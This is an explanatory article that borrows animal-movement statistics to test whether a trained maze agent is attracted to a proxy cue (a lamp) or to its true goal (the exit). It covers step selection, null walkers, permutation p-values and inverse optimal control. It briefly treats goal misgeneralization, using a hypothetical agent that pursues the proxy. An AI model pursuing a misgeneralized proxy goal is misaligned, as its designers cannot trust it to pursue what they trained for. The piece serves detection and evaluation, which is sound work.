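Nobody knows a wild animal's true selection coefficient, so Avgar and colleagues tested their method on simulated animals. Each animal lived on a grid of 11,600 hexagonal cells and, at each time step, either stayed put or moved to a neighbouring cell. Its preference for good habitat had a strength of 1, and without any preference it would have moved half the time. They simulated 1,000 landscapes at each of five levels of clumping, from habitat scattered at random to habitat in large blocks. To imitate a tracking collar, they kept only one position in 100.

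All the methods overestimated the preference. The RSF gave about 1.6 where the habitat was scattered and about 2 where it was in large blocks. Step selection came closer to 1 and varied much less between landscapes. Avgar and colleagues don't regard the excess as bias in the ordinary sense, because an estimate from every hundredth position describes the pattern at that interval, whereas the true value describes a single tick.

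The doubling occurs because an animal that likes good ground is more likely to step onto it and less likely to step off, so over a long period the preference counts nearly twice. This is one reason the coefficients of an RSF and an SSF differ in meaning although their formulas look alike, as *Consistent multiscale modelling of movement and habitat selection* points out. A maze log contains every move, so there is no gap between ticks and records unless the designer has thinned the log to reduce autocorrelation.

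Some models in the simulation included the average habitat quality along each step as well as the quality at its end. Where the habitat was scattered, one widely used version gave the path a negative coefficient, misleadingly suggesting that the animals avoided good habitat on their way. The coefficient was negative because animals that reached good habitat tended to stop there, so few steps crossed it and ended beyond it. Similarly, an agent strongly attracted to lamps will seldom walk past one, so a designer who used "passed a lamp" as a feature might wrongly conclude that the agent dislikes them.

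In a separate test, the animals moved according to the SSF, and the team used every position. The true preference was 0, 1 or 2, and the estimates were correct on average in all three cases. So the estimates did not tend to show a preference when there was none, provided the model had the right form. About 400 positions were enough, and more data improved the precision only slightly. The movement terms were much less reliable, and some were wrong by a factor of about ten even with fairly large samples.

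### One seal and five models

Real tracks are harder to interpret because there is no known true value to check against. Florko and colleagues fitted five models to 140 daily positions of one ringed seal in Hudson Bay, with prey diversity as the only feature.

A resource selection function (RSF) fitted to the seal's full track found significant selection for diverse prey. When only every tenth position was kept, the estimate was about the same size but no longer significant, a difference attributed to autocorrelation. Two step selection functions (SSFs), one of which let prey diversity affect the length of the seal's steps, gave much smaller coefficients that were not significantly different from zero.

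The fifth was a hidden Markov model, in which the animal switches between unobserved behaviours that are inferred from its speed and turning. It doesn't estimate selection, because it doesn't compare used places with available ones. It sorted the seal's days into slow, moderate and fast movement. Where prey was more diverse, slow movement was more likely and moderate movement less likely, while the probability of fast movement hardly changed.

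The maps based on these models differed too. The RSF maps showed the seal mostly in a small part of the bay with diverse prey, while the SSF maps showed it spread fairly evenly across the bay.

The results are compatible if the seal drifted into an area with diverse prey for no particular reason and then slowed down there. Its many daily positions in the area would raise the RSF coefficient, and its slow movement would show up in the hidden Markov model, but its choices from one day to the next would show no preference. An agent that lingers in lamplight without ever steering towards a lamp would produce similar results. For the seal, this is only one possibility, because the data covered a single animal, the prey measurements were coarse, and a modest preference could easily go undetected in 140 steps.

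### When the kernel is wrong

The result in the junction example depends on the figures for habit, and one set of figures may not fit every junction. Suppose the agent goes ahead at 70% of the junctions that follow a long corridor, and at 30% of the others. If the two kinds are equally common, the average is 50%, as before. If lamps appear only at junctions after long corridors, and always straight ahead, an agent that ignores them will still go ahead 70% of the time at those junctions. Against the average kernel, the odds ratio is (0.7/0.3) ÷ (0.5/0.5), or 2.33, and β is 0.85. That is almost as large as the real attraction in the earlier example, but it comes entirely from a habit that the kernel left out. The designer can fix this by fitting a separate kernel for each kind of junction, but only after noticing that the kinds differ. Behavioural modes and memory cause the same problem in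 ways that are harder to notice.

Omitting a second attraction from the model can bias the estimate similarly. Dejeante, Lemaire‐Patin and Chamaillé‐Jammes (2025), in *How Can Overlooking Social Interactions, Space Familiarity or Other “Invisible Landscapes”*, simulated animals that preferred one type of habitat and also preferred places they had visited before. When the analysis ignored familiarity, it estimated a habitat coefficient of 4.7 instead of the true value of 4. When the animals avoided familiar places, the estimate was too low. The analysis used an RSF, but an SSF that omitted familiarity could have the same kind of error. In the lamp maze, the obvious attraction that a model might omit is again the exit.

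The opposite mistake is to count part of the attraction as part of the movement kernel. Suppose the log contains 100 junctions with a lamp on the left, where the agent turned left 40 times, and 100 junctions with no lamp, where it turned left 20 times. A designer who estimates the habit from all 200 junctions gets a left-turn rate of 30%. Against that rate, the odds ratio for the lamp is (0.4/0.6) ÷ (0.3/0.7), or 1.56, so β is 0.44 instead of 0.98, which understates the attraction by more than half. Estimating the habit and the attraction together recovers the full value, because the lamp-free junctions then determine the kernel.

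Joint estimation can't separate habit from attraction if the lamp is always in the same place relative to the agent. Suppose every junction in the log had a lamp on the left, and the agent turned left 40% of the time. A 40% habit of turning left with no attraction would fit the data perfectly, but so would a 20% habit with β at 0.98, and countless combinations in between. More data of the same kind would not distinguish them. The designer needs junctions where the lamp is absent or in a different direction.

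Using another trained agent's movement kernel, as ecologists do with other animals, is risky. Another network with the same training may have learned the same attraction. A network trained without lamps would not have that attraction, but it may have learned different movement habits.

Step selection also has trouble with policies that always choose the same action in the same situation. If an agent never turns left at a junction unless it sees a lamp there, its kernel for left turns is zero, and zero multiplied by exp(β) is still zero. The model then treats a left turn as impossible, however attractive the lamp. If the designer fits the kernel and β together, some of the coefficients will grow towards infinity, so the regression can't give a sensible estimate of the lamp's effect even though the lamp clearly changes the agent's behaviour.

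A more flexible model removes some of these difficulties. Fronville and colleagues replaced both the kernel and the preference with a single neural network that scores a possible step from its features. On simulated tracks with simple linear effects, the network recovered the same effect sizes and p-values as the usual regression. It could also detect interactions that nobody had specified, so it might pick up a change in the agent's behavior after long corridors.

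But such a network contains no separate kernel and no β. To measure the lamp's effect, the designer has to change the lamp feature and see how the predicted moves change. This is close to the definition of attraction, except that it tests a model of the agent instead of the agent itself. The predictions are trustworthy only for situations like those in the log. If the lamp was on the left at every junction, the network's prediction of what the agent would do without the lamp is no better supported than the regression's.

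## How often would a wandering agent reach the place by chance?

Step selection analyzes one move at a time, whereas the designer originally counted whole runs. The agent came within two squares of the lamp in 60 of 100 mazes, and some of those visits would have happened even if the lamp had no effect on it. Placing the lamp at random doesn't show how many, because the chance of passing it at least once depends on how much of the maze the agent covers. An agent that keeps entering new corridors will pass the lamp in more mazes than one that keeps doubling back, even if neither responds to it.

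A null movement model estimates this chance by simulating a mover that moves like the agent but ignores the lamp. Liu, Dodge and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Avoidance dynamics in tiger-leopard coexistence*. The analyst chooses a statistic, calculates it for many simulated tracks, and checks where the observed value falls among the simulated ones. Their statistics measured how often tigers and leopards in a Thai reserve met or followed one another. They simulated each animal separately, up to 1,000 times for each period of about six weeks, so any meeting between simulated animals happened by chance.

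### A p-value from simulated tracks

In the lamp maze, the statistic can be the number of mazes, out of 100, in which the agent comes within two squares of the lamp. The designer builds a walker that goes ahead, left, right and back as often as the agent does when no lamp is in sight. The walker runs through the same 100 mazes, from the same starting points and for as many steps as the agent took. The designer repeats this 999 times. Suppose the simulated counts average 49, and 19 of the 999 are 60 or more. Then

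p = (19 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1) = 20/1000 = 0.02

Each added 1 counts the agent's own result. If the agent moved just as the walker does, its count would be one more draw from the same distribution. It would be equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so it would land in the top 20 only 2% of the time.

Many analysts leave out the ones added to the numerator and denominator. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows why this is a mistake. The difference between 19/999 and 20/1000 is trivial, but with only 20 simulations and a cutoff of 0.05, the paper's formula gives a true false positive rate of 2/21, or 9.5%. Leaving out the ones can also give a p-value of exactly zero. In the paper's example, a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of zero, and no correction for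 multiple testing would remove them.

A designer who screens 500 objects in the same environment and applies the Bonferroni correction needs at least 9,999 simulations. The correction divides the cutoff by the number of tests, which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0001, and a valid p-value can't get that low with fewer simulations.

The estimated strength of the attraction is 60 − 49, or 11 extra visits per 100 mazes. The p-value doesn't measure that strength. The estimate is accurate only if the walker reaches the place about as often as an agent with no attraction to it would.

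### Ways to wander

*Using pseudo-absence models to test for environmental selection in marine movement ecology* (Pinti, Shatley and colleagues, 2022) compares four kinds of walker that can serve as null models. Each draws a length and a direction for every step.

In Brownian motion, all directions are equally likely and the step lengths cluster around the animal's average. A Lévy walk also has no preferred direction, but the chance of a step of length l is proportional to l^−μ, with μ usually between 1 and 3. Most steps are short and a few are very long, so analysts often cap the length. A correlated random walk draws its turning angles from the animal's own track, so it tends to keep its heading. A joint correlated random walk draws each length and turn as a pair, so long steps come with small turns, as they do in migrating animals.

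In a maze where every step is one cell, Brownian motion corresponds to an agent that picks a neighbouring cell at random, and the correlated walk corresponds to the walker with the fitted kernel. A maze version of the Lévy walk would draw at random how far the agent runs before it changes direction. In the joint version, the chance of turning would depend on how far the agent had just run, which would capture the habit of going straight on after a long corridor.

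Other null models reuse the recorded track, either by rotating it about its starting point or by keeping the positions and shuffling their dates. Pinti and colleagues consider these methods better suited to land animals, or to animals that stay near home, because for others they can produce positions the animal could not have reached. In a maze, a rotated track would run through walls. Shuffling the dates makes sense when the feature moves, as a tiger does. But it doesn't change the number of positions beside a fixed lamp, so the time the agent spent there could never look unusual.

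### False positives in sharks with no preference

Pinti and colleagues tested their four null models on simulated sharks whose preferences they had set. Each shark swam 50 km a day for 80 days over real maps of sea-surface temperature. Its heading was drawn from a von Mises distribution centred on the direction of the warmest water within 50 km, and the concentration κ set the strength of the preference. At κ = 0 the shark ignored temperature, and at κ = 20 it swam almost straight for the warmest water. The team simulated 100 sharks at each of nine values of κ. For each shark, they generated 100 tracks from each null model, restarting the tracks at the shark's position each month so that they stayed in the same part of the ocean.

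The team used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare temperatures along the shark's track with those along the null tracks. Each set of temperatures has a curve showing what fraction lies below any given value, and the test statistic, D, is the largest gap between the two curves. They tested once for a preference for warmer water and once for colder, with a cutoff of 0.05 each time.

When κ was above 2, nearly every shark tested positive for warm water and almost none for cold. When κ was zero, so that the sharks were indifferent to temperature, about 40% tested positive for warm water and about 40% for cold, although a sound test would give 5% for each. All four nulls did about equally badly. The team says the two correlated walks followed the same rules as the indifferent sharks, so unrealistic movement in the nulls can't fully explain the false positives.

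Pooling tracks helped detect a preference when there was one. At κ = 0.5, 15 pooled tracks were enough to get the right answer every time. At κ = 0.25 it took 80, or more than 17 years of daily positions. But when there was no preference, some false positives remained even with all 100 tracks pooled. With the Lévy null, the share of tests that wrongly showed a preference for cold water climbed towards 100% as more data was added.

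Pinti and colleagues attribute the high error rate partly to the number of tests they ran. Running more tests raises the chance of at least one false positive, but it doesn't raise the proportion of tests that come out positive, which should have stayed at 5%. A more likely cause is that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes independent observations, and daily temperatures along a shark's track aren't independent. Neither are a maze agent's successive positions. *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test* (Chandy, Schifano and colleagues, 2025) describes overlooking this assumption as a prevalent misuse of the test.

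Correlation between consecutive values can greatly increase the rate of false positives. *Goodness-of-fit tests with dependent observations* (Chicheportiche and Bouchaud, 2011) simulated series of 2,500 values that followed the distribution being tested, yet the ordinary p-values were much too small. *Testing for differences between two distributions in the presence of serial correlation* (Lanzante) found false-positive rates of roughly 30 to 50% when consecutive values were as strongly correlated as daily temperatures may be. A common formula for the effective sample size is n(1 − r)/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between one day's value and the next. If r were 0.9 along a shark's track, 80 days of data would provide about as much information as four independent days.

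Even 50% is well short of the combined 80% from the sharks' two tests. Drift could account for the rest. Unlike Lanzante's series, which fluctuated around a fixed average, a wandering shark has no average position to return to. If it happens to drift south for a month, most of that month's positions will be warmer than those of the null tracks, which spread out from the same point in every direction. An 80-day track contains only about three such months, so it may be closer to three observations than to 80. In the extreme case, where each track amounted to a single observation, almost every shark would test positive, half for warm water and half for cold. The actual figures, 40% each, are not far from that.

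The error rate under the Lévy null climbs towards 100% with more tracks, which dependence between positions within a track can't explain. Each additional track brings independent evidence along with its near-duplicate positions, so dependence alone should leave the error rate roughly unchanged. The climb suggests a real difference between the null and the sharks, which the test detects more reliably with more data. The Lévy walkers moved differently from the sharks and presumably strayed into slightly warmer water on average, which made the sharks appear to prefer the cold.

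The ranking method from the lamp example avoids the dependence problem. It reduces each track to one number, such as its average temperature, and compares the real track's number with those from the simulated tracks. Successive positions in the simulated tracks also depend on one another, so the false-positive rate should stay near 5% if the null is right. For tests of whether a single series follows a given distribution, Chandy and colleagues instead propose resampling blocks of consecutive values, which preserves the dependence within each block. But a common rule sets the block length at the cube root of the number of values. For an 80-day track that is about five days, too short to preserve a month of drift.

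Pinti and colleagues also applied their test to 57 real blue sharks from the north-east Pacific, with a median track of 88 days. Tested one at a time, 20 sharks appeared to select warmer water, 5 colder water and 32 neither. Given the test's error rate, no individual result is strong evidence, but the imbalance between warm and cold is better evidence. If the 25 positive results were independent and equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur about 0.4% of the time. When the team pooled the sharks by quarter or by longer periods, every test for warm water was positive and every test for cold water was negative.

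Even so, the sharks may not have been seeking warmth. Most were tagged in cool feeding grounds off California, and they tend to move south afterwards. A shark going south for another reason would still end up in warmer water, much as an agent looking for exits will come across lamps. The team thinks a preference for warmth is a reasonable explanation, since blue sharks warm up near the surface before diving, but acknowledges that the method can't identify the cause.

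### Nulls that are too different or too similar

Pinti and colleagues warn of two opposite errors in choosing a null model. The "Jack Horner effect" occurs when the null is so unlike the animal that rejecting it is trivial. A shark that crosses an ocean will experience different temperatures from a Brownian walker that never goes far, whether or not the shark responds to temperature. The "Narcissus effect" occurs when the null follows the animal's track so closely that it reproduces the animal's preference. If the team had restarted its simulated tracks at the real shark's position every few days, the simulated sharks would have stayed in warm water because the real one did. A simulated maze agent that restarts at the real agent's position every five steps will often restart beside the lamp because the real agent is often there.

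They advise using several nulls. This shows whether the result depends on the choice of null, but it doesn't protect against a fault common to all of them, and all four of their nulls gave the same 40%.

The result also depends on the limits an analyst places on the simulated tracks. Cusack, Kohl and colleagues (2019), in *Weak spatiotemporal response of prey to predation risk*, tested whether elk in Yellowstone avoid wolves. For each of 69 winter tracks they simulated 1,000 correlated random walks, within the same range of elevations and an area of the same size. In one version the walks could start anywhere in the winter range, which tests whether elk settle away from danger. In the other they started somewhere on the elk's own track, which takes the choice of neighbourhood as given. An agent that crossed the maze to settle near the lamp might differ from the simulated walks in the first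 version but not in the second.

Neither version showed any elk avoiding the areas that wolves used most, or those where wolves had killed most elk. In the second version, two elk used open ground less than expected. The test could easily have missed weak avoidance, because the team multiplied each p-value by the number of elk tracks from that winter. In a winter with 22 tracks, an elk counted as avoiding the wolves only if it overlapped with them less than at least 999 of its 1,000 null tracks did.

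### Ants and shuffled positions

Some earlier studies of ants and bumblebees built null tracks by picking positions at random from the tracks of nestmates. Richardson, Giuggioli and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring site fidelity and spatial segregation within animal societies*, show that these tracks contain far more long jumps and sudden reversals than real ones. A difference between a real track and a null track is therefore weak evidence of the animal's preferences.

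Shuffling can even reverse the result. Suppose an agent visits the lamp once in a 100-step run and stays for 10 steps. Shuffling its positions scatters those 10 steps into about nine separate visits. The agent's actual count of one visit then looks unusually low, as if it avoided the lamp.

Richardson and colleagues instead simulated each ant by sampling steps and turns from its own track. The simulated ant started where the real one did, and the program resampled any step that would have crossed the nest wall. The team made 10,000 tracks for each of 335 ants, divided the nest into 3 mm squares, and compared the real and simulated visits to each square.

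They also tried a cruder statistic, the total area each ant covered, and 183 ants were no different from their null tracks on that measure. Yet 81 of those 183 had visited at least one square significantly more often or less often than expected. After the team's correction for testing many squares, only about nine ants should have done so by chance. An ant can favour a few spots and still cover an ordinary amount of ground, so a designer interested in the lamp should count visits to the lamp rather than summarise the whole track.

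This null can make a place where an agent gets stuck look like a place it is drawn to. A real animal may do all its resting in one place, but a walker that draws each step separately scatters its pauses all over the nest, so the resting place would seem to attract the animal. Richardson and colleagues reduce the problem by counting each uninterrupted stay as one visit, however long it lasts.

### Mice that seemed to prefer the edge

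In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) let mice explore a dark maze for seven hours. The maze had 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. It was designed to be as symmetrical as possible, but the mice visited the outermost dead ends 2.2 times as often as the innermost ones. In *Temporal Persistence Explains Mice Exploration in a Labyrinth*, Singla and Mattar (2024) simulated a walker that chose at random at every junction and found no such preference. Compared with this random walker, the mice seem drawn to the edge.

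Rosenberg and colleagues then built a walker with four turning habits measured from the mice, which it applied in the same way at every junction. For instance, the mice tended to continue through a junction instead of turning back, and to alternate left and right turns. This walker visited the outer dead ends 1.97 times as often as the inner ones, so the habits account for about four-fifths of the apparent preference.

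If the mice sought the edge, that preference might have influenced the measured habits. Singla and Mattar's walker is less open to this objection because they didn't fit it to the mice's turns. It picks a direction at random, draws a run length n with probability proportional to n⁻², and keeps going for that length. It has no goal, but it favoured the outer dead ends by a factor of 2.28, compared with about 2.3 for the mice by their count.

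A more detailed model by Rosenberg and colleagues matched the mice's ratio of 2.20 exactly. But it predicts each move from the particular places the mouse has just passed through, so it could reproduce a preference for a place as easily as a habit of turning. Its success may therefore reflect the Narcissus effect.

Habits also affect how much of a maze the mover sees. The mice had seen half of the dead ends after a little over 80 visits to dead ends, while a random walker needed about 140. If we used a random walker as the baseline, we would therefore underestimate how many lamps an efficient explorer passes when it is indifferent to them.

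The symmetry of the maze provided another baseline, which needed no simulation. For ten of the mice, one dead end supplied water, and the team compared trips there with trips to three dead ends in equivalent positions. At first, one mouse made long direct trips to the water no more often than to the others. After about 35 minutes in the maze, its rate of long direct trips to the water suddenly rose fivefold. A designer could compare the lamp with unlit spots in equivalent positions, provided the agent's habits don't favour one position over another. For example, an agent that follows the right-hand wall may reach the lamp and the mirror-image spot at quite different rates.

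### A ladder of nulls for a trained agent

The designer of the lamp maze can rerun the agent in an altered maze or train another agent, which makes some nulls possible that ecologists rarely have. The table gives invented counts for five nulls in the same 100 mazes, to compare with the trained agent's count of 60.

| Null | Mazes with a visit to the lamp's spot | What a clearly higher count for the trained agent would rule out |
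|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 22 | The layout of the maze explains all the visits |
| Untrained network | 9 | The network's design and starting weights explain them |
| Walker with the agent's fitted kernel | 49 | The measured habits of movement explain them |
| Same agent, lamp removed | 58 | The agent would have made them all without the lamp |
| Agent trained without the proxy | 57 | Training without a link between lamp and exit would have produced them too |

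Random actions are the easiest null model to simulate, and some measures of goal-directedness use the same baseline. But almost any competent agent covers more of the maze than one acting at random, so more lamp visits than the baseline are weak evidence that the agent is drawn to lamps, and may be only a Jack Horner effect.

An untrained network has the same structure as the trained agent but keeps its random starting weights. It may already favour one action or respond to bright objects. If it approaches lamps as often as the trained agent does, we have no reason to credit training with the behaviour. A low count of approaches is less informative, because the untrained network may spend the whole run pushing against a wall.

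The fitted walker, which gave the p-value of 0.02, is a more demanding comparison. But it doesn't look for the exit or remember where it has been. An agent that does both will cover more ground in the same number of steps and pass more lamps. In these invented figures, removing the lamp lowers the count only to 58, so 9 of the 11 extra visits were not due to the lamp. The low p-value reflected a real difference between the agent and the walker, but mostly in how well they searched.

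Removing the lamp gives p₀ directly, but a designer who has only a log and a map of the mazes has to use random actions and the fitted walker to estimate it.

The last null helps explain where an attraction came from. Suppose another agent visits the spot in 60 mazes with the lamp and 15 without it. The lamp clearly attracts this agent, but the agent might approach any bright object. To check, the designer can train more networks in mazes with the lamp placed at random, so that lamps are familiar but don't predict the exit. If those networks make 20 visits with the lamp and 15 without, the link between lamp and exit accounts for about 40 of the first agent's 45 extra visits. Training without lamps would give a poorer comparison, because the networks might approach or avoid the lamp merely because it was new. The designer also needs several networks of each kind.

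## Is the agent drawn to the place itself or only passing through it?

A step-selection coefficient can show that an agent favours moves towards the lamp, but the agent may only be passing through the lamp's square on its way to somewhere else. Commuters, similarly, walk to the station every morning without wanting to spend the day there.

The coefficient can't show whether an agent is drawn to a place or only passing through it. A result from optimal control, the mathematics of choosing the best actions over time, shows that for one class of agents the coefficient measures the value of the next position, which includes everything the agent can expect to follow from it. Two agents with quite different rewards can therefore have exactly the same coefficient.

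### From a price on movement to a selection coefficient

Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, describes an agent with a default way of moving, which plays the same part as the movement kernel φ in step selection. The agent can change the probabilities of its next moves, though it can't make an impossible move possible. It pays a price for any change. If p(s′) is the chance it gives to moving to state s′, then

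price = the sum of p(s′) ln(p(s′) ÷ φ(s′)) over every reachable state s′

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero if the agent follows its default and grows as the agent departs from it.

Todorov's simplest example is a coin that is fair by default. Tails has no penalty and heads has a penalty of 1. The agent does best to bias the coin so that heads comes up 27% of the time. Ruling out heads altogether would incur a penalty of ln 2, or 0.69, which is more than the fair coin's average penalty of 0.5.

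Todorov works with costs, but changing the signs turns them into rewards. Let V(s′) be the value of the next state, meaning the reward there plus all later rewards, less the price of any later departures from the default. There is no discounting. The agent then chooses p to maximize

(the sum of p(s′)V(s′)) − price

Let Z be the sum of φ(s′) exp(V(s′)) over every reachable state. Dividing φ(s′) exp(V(s′)) by Z makes it a proper probability distribution. With a little rearranging, the quantity to maximize becomes ln Z minus the divergence between p and that distribution. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best choice is therefore

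p(s′) = φ(s′) exp(V(s′)) ÷ Z

This is the formula for an SSF, with V(s′) in place of βx(s′). Since the best the agent can do from here is ln Z, the value of its present state s is

V(s) = r(s) + ln Z

where r(s) is the reward at s. Some inverse reinforcement learning algorithms use this second equation to work back from values to rewards.

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, fit the model to observed moves by maximum likelihood. In one version they write the value as a weighted sum of features, so their weights are equivalent to selection coefficients, apart from the sign.

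Schafer, Wikle and Hooten (2020), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement*, applied the same model to animals. They point out that adding a constant to every value leaves the agent's moves unchanged, so an observer can infer only differences in value from the moves. They compare this to resource selection, where ecologists can estimate only relative probabilities.

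One of their simulations shows how two states can have the same immediate reward but different values. Each simulated animal received no penalty while it was heading the same way as its neighbours, and a larger penalty as its heading diverged, up to a maximum of 5 per step for anything beyond 25 degrees. An animal facing 30 degrees away and one facing 150 degrees away therefore received the same penalty at that moment. But the second had further to turn, and no animal could turn more than about 90 degrees in one step, so it could expect to receive the maximum penalty for longer, which made its value lower.

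### Two agents at one fork

Suppose a corridor in the maze forks, with one branch leading to a cell with a lamp and the other to a blank cell. By default, an agent takes each branch half the time. From the lamp cell, by default it goes to the exit half the time and into a dead end the other half. The blank cell leads only to a dead end. The run ends at the exit or a dead end, and dead ends give no reward.

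Agent A gets 2 for reaching the exit and nothing for the lamp. The value of the lamp cell is

V(lamp cell) = 0 + ln(0.5 × e² + 0.5 × e⁰) = ln 4.19 = 1.43

and the value of the blank cell is zero. The chance that A takes the lamp's branch is (0.5 × 4.19) ÷ (0.5 × 4.19 + 0.5 × 1), or 81%.

Agent B gets a reward of 1.43 for reaching the lamp and none for reaching the exit. It gets no reward after the lamp, so the value of the lamp cell is 1.43 + ln 1, which is again 1.43. B also takes the lamp's branch 81% of the time.

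If a designer fits an SSF to either agent's choices at the fork, with a feature equal to 1 for the lamp's branch, the estimated odds of taking that branch are 4.19 to 1. The default odds are 1 to 1, so β is ln 4.19, or 1.43. More passes through the fork would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't help the designer distinguish between the two explanations.

Countless agents in between give the lamp cell the same value. For example, one that gets 0.81 for the lamp and 1 for the exit gives the cell a value of 0.81 + ln(0.5 × e¹ + 0.5), or 1.43.

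The designer of the lamp maze rewarded agents only for exits, but Agent B stands for a network that behaves as though it had been rewarded for lamps. Agent B's "reward" is whatever number would explain its moves, which is the sense of the word that matters for goal misgeneralization.

### What tells the two agents apart

The two agents behave differently once they reach the lamp. A goes on to the exit with probability (0.5 × e²) ÷ (0.5 × e² + 0.5), or 88%. B has no reason to depart from its default, so it goes to the exit 50% of the time. This 38-point difference is easy to detect. In 100 runs, each agent reaches the lamp cell about 81 times, so the standard error of B's 50% is under 6 percentage points.

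The designer can also move the exit behind the blank cell, so that the lamp cell leads only to a dead end. The blank cell is then worth 1.43 to A and the lamp cell nothing, so A takes the lamp's branch 19% of the time. B still takes it 81% of the time. The agent that gets something from both the lamp and the exit would take it 55% of the time, because the lamp adds 0.81 to its branch, only slightly more than the 0.62 the exit adds to the other.

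This test works only if the agent can tell that the exit has moved. V is the agent's estimate of a state's value, based on what it has learned and can observe, so it may be wrong. If A couldn't see the exit from the fork and had learned that exits are always beside lamps, it would still take the lamp's branch 81% of the time after the exit moved, just as B does.

| Observation | A, with the exit in view | A, relying on lamps | B |
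|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the lamp's branch | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Takes that branch after the designer deletes the lamp | 81% | 50% | 50% |
| Takes the lamp's branch when the exit is behind the blank cell | 19% | 81% | 81% |
| From the lamp cell, goes to the exit and not the dead end | 88% | 88% | 50% |

Deleting the lamp shows whether the lamp itself attracts the agent. It does not attract the A that can see the exit, which only passes through the lamp's cell on the way to somewhere else. For the A that relies on lamps, the attraction is 31 percentage points, the same as for B, even though this A uses lamps only as signs. Only the last row distinguishes this A from B.

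The last row is informative only if the agent has more than one option after it arrives. If the lamp cell led only to the exit, both agents would go there every time.

### How far this applies to a trained network

Most trained agents are not subject to Todorov's penalty for departing from default behavior. Some training methods reward an agent for keeping its actions unpredictable, which is equivalent to applying this penalty with a default that gives every action an equal chance. For other agents, the formula is at best an approximation.

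Dvijotham and Todorov tested their method on a grid world with obstacles, where the agent was penalized for the squares it occupied but not for departing from a default. They computed the best policy with standard methods and gave their own method the exact frequencies of the moves that policy would produce. The recovered values were very similar to the true ones. A policy based on them incurred a total penalty 6% higher than the best possible on a small grid and 0.3% higher on a large one. Dvijotham and Todorov acknowledge that nothing guarantees such a close match.

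Each move in that test had a 10% chance of going astray, so even the best policy sometimes entered each neighbouring square. In a maze where moves never fail, the best policy would always take the better branch. The coefficient would then grow without limit, and would show which branch had the higher value but not by how much.

If the agent's penalty for departing from its habits is α times the divergence, its moves follow φ exp(V/α), so the fitted coefficient β is V/α. Doubling both the rewards and α would leave its behaviour unchanged. A network with a larger β than another may therefore value the lamp more, or it may depart from its habits more readily.

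V also depends only on where a move ends, but Potts and Börger allow an SSF to include features of the starting point or the ground in between. For example, a coefficient for crossing a patch of light on the way to the next position would describe the move and couldn't be read as the value of a state.

The ambiguity at the fork remains as serious as before. Whatever rule a network follows, its choice there can reflect both the lamp and what lies beyond it, and a single coefficient combines the two influences.

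### Ecologists and the reasons for a choice

Ecologists often describe step selection in terms of motives. Potts and Börger call it a popular way to infer what drives movement decisions. Avgar and colleagues write of where the animal "wants" to be (their quotation marks). In Todorov's model, the selection part of the formula shows where the animal would like to be next, which may only be on the way to somewhere else.

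Pinti and colleagues use the term "realized selection" for a pattern that appears in a track but may not be what ultimately drives the movement, as when sharks migrating south end up in warmer water. The distinction also applies to waypoints, since an animal may choose a mountain pass on every journey to reach the valley behind it.

Schafer and colleagues faced this problem when they analyzed 26 trials in which ten guppies started in one corner of a tank and could swim to a sheltered corner opposite. They described each fish by the angle between its heading and the group's average heading, and the angle between its heading and the direction of the shelter. The estimated value was highest when a fish was roughly aligned with the group, and it depended less sharply on the direction of the shelter. The results were similar under two assumptions about the default movement. They conclude that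 the guppies valued moving together more than heading for shelter.

"Valued" is the right word, but it doesn't explain why the guppies stayed with the group. They might get something from company, or the group might help them reach shelter safely. Each recording ended when the first guppy reached the sheltered corner, so the recordings don't show what the fish did afterwards.

How often an animal's collar records its position also affects which places look attractive. Suppose the designer of the fork had only the start and end of each run. By default, an agent would reach the exit in 25% of runs. Agent A reaches it in 71%, so the coefficient for the exit is ln[(0.71/0.29) ÷ (0.25/0.75)], or 2.0, which happens to equal its reward. Agent B reaches it in 40%, for a coefficient of 0.71. B gets no reward from exits, but it passes through the lamp cell so often that it reaches the exit more than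 it would by default. Without records from the lamp cell, the designer would attribute the lamp's attraction to the exit. Recording only the fork can lead to the opposite error.

Some models use what the animal does at a location. *Multi-mode movement decisions across widely ranging behavioral processes* combines an SSF with a hidden Markov model, so that an animal has one set of selection coefficients while travelling and another while encamped. The coefficients differed between the two modes in all three species studied (mule deer, bison and zebras). A feature that an animal favours only while travelling is more likely to be a waypoint than one it also favours while encamped. The equivalent for an agent would be to estimate the lamp's coefficient separately for periods when the agent is travelling and periods when it lingers. However, this wouldn't distinguish A from B at the fork, because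 both are moving there.

### Adding the exit to the model

The usual statistical remedy is to include the suspected goal as another feature. At the fork, the model then has one yes-or-no term for whether a branch has the lamp and another for whether it has the exit. Suppose the agent can see both, and the log contains some forks where the lamp and exit are on the same side and some where they are on opposite sides. The log-odds of taking the lamp's branch equal the lamp coefficient plus the exit coefficient when the two are on the same side, and the lamp coefficient minus the exit coefficient when they are on opposite sides.

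For agent A, the log-odds are 1.43 when the lamp and the exit are together and −1.43 when they are apart, so the lamp's coefficient is 0 and the exit's is 1.43. For B, the log-odds are 1.43 in both cases, so the lamp's coefficient is 1.43 and the exit's is 0. For the agent in between, the lamp's coefficient is 0.81, which equals the reward it gets from lamps.

This works only if the log contains enough forks where the lamp and exit are on different sides. If they are always on the same side, the two features are identical and the regression can't divide the 1.43 between them. Training mazes are nearly as bad. Suppose the lamp and exit are on the same side at 980 of 1,000 forks. Without a term for the exit, agent A would have a lamp coefficient of about 1.36 even though it isn't drawn to lamps. Adding the term brings the expected coefficient down to about zero, but the standard error is about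 0.29 because nearly all the information for separating the two effects comes from the other 20 forks. With 500 forks of each kind, the standard error would be 0.08. The designer would need nearly 13,000 forks from the training mazes to match that.

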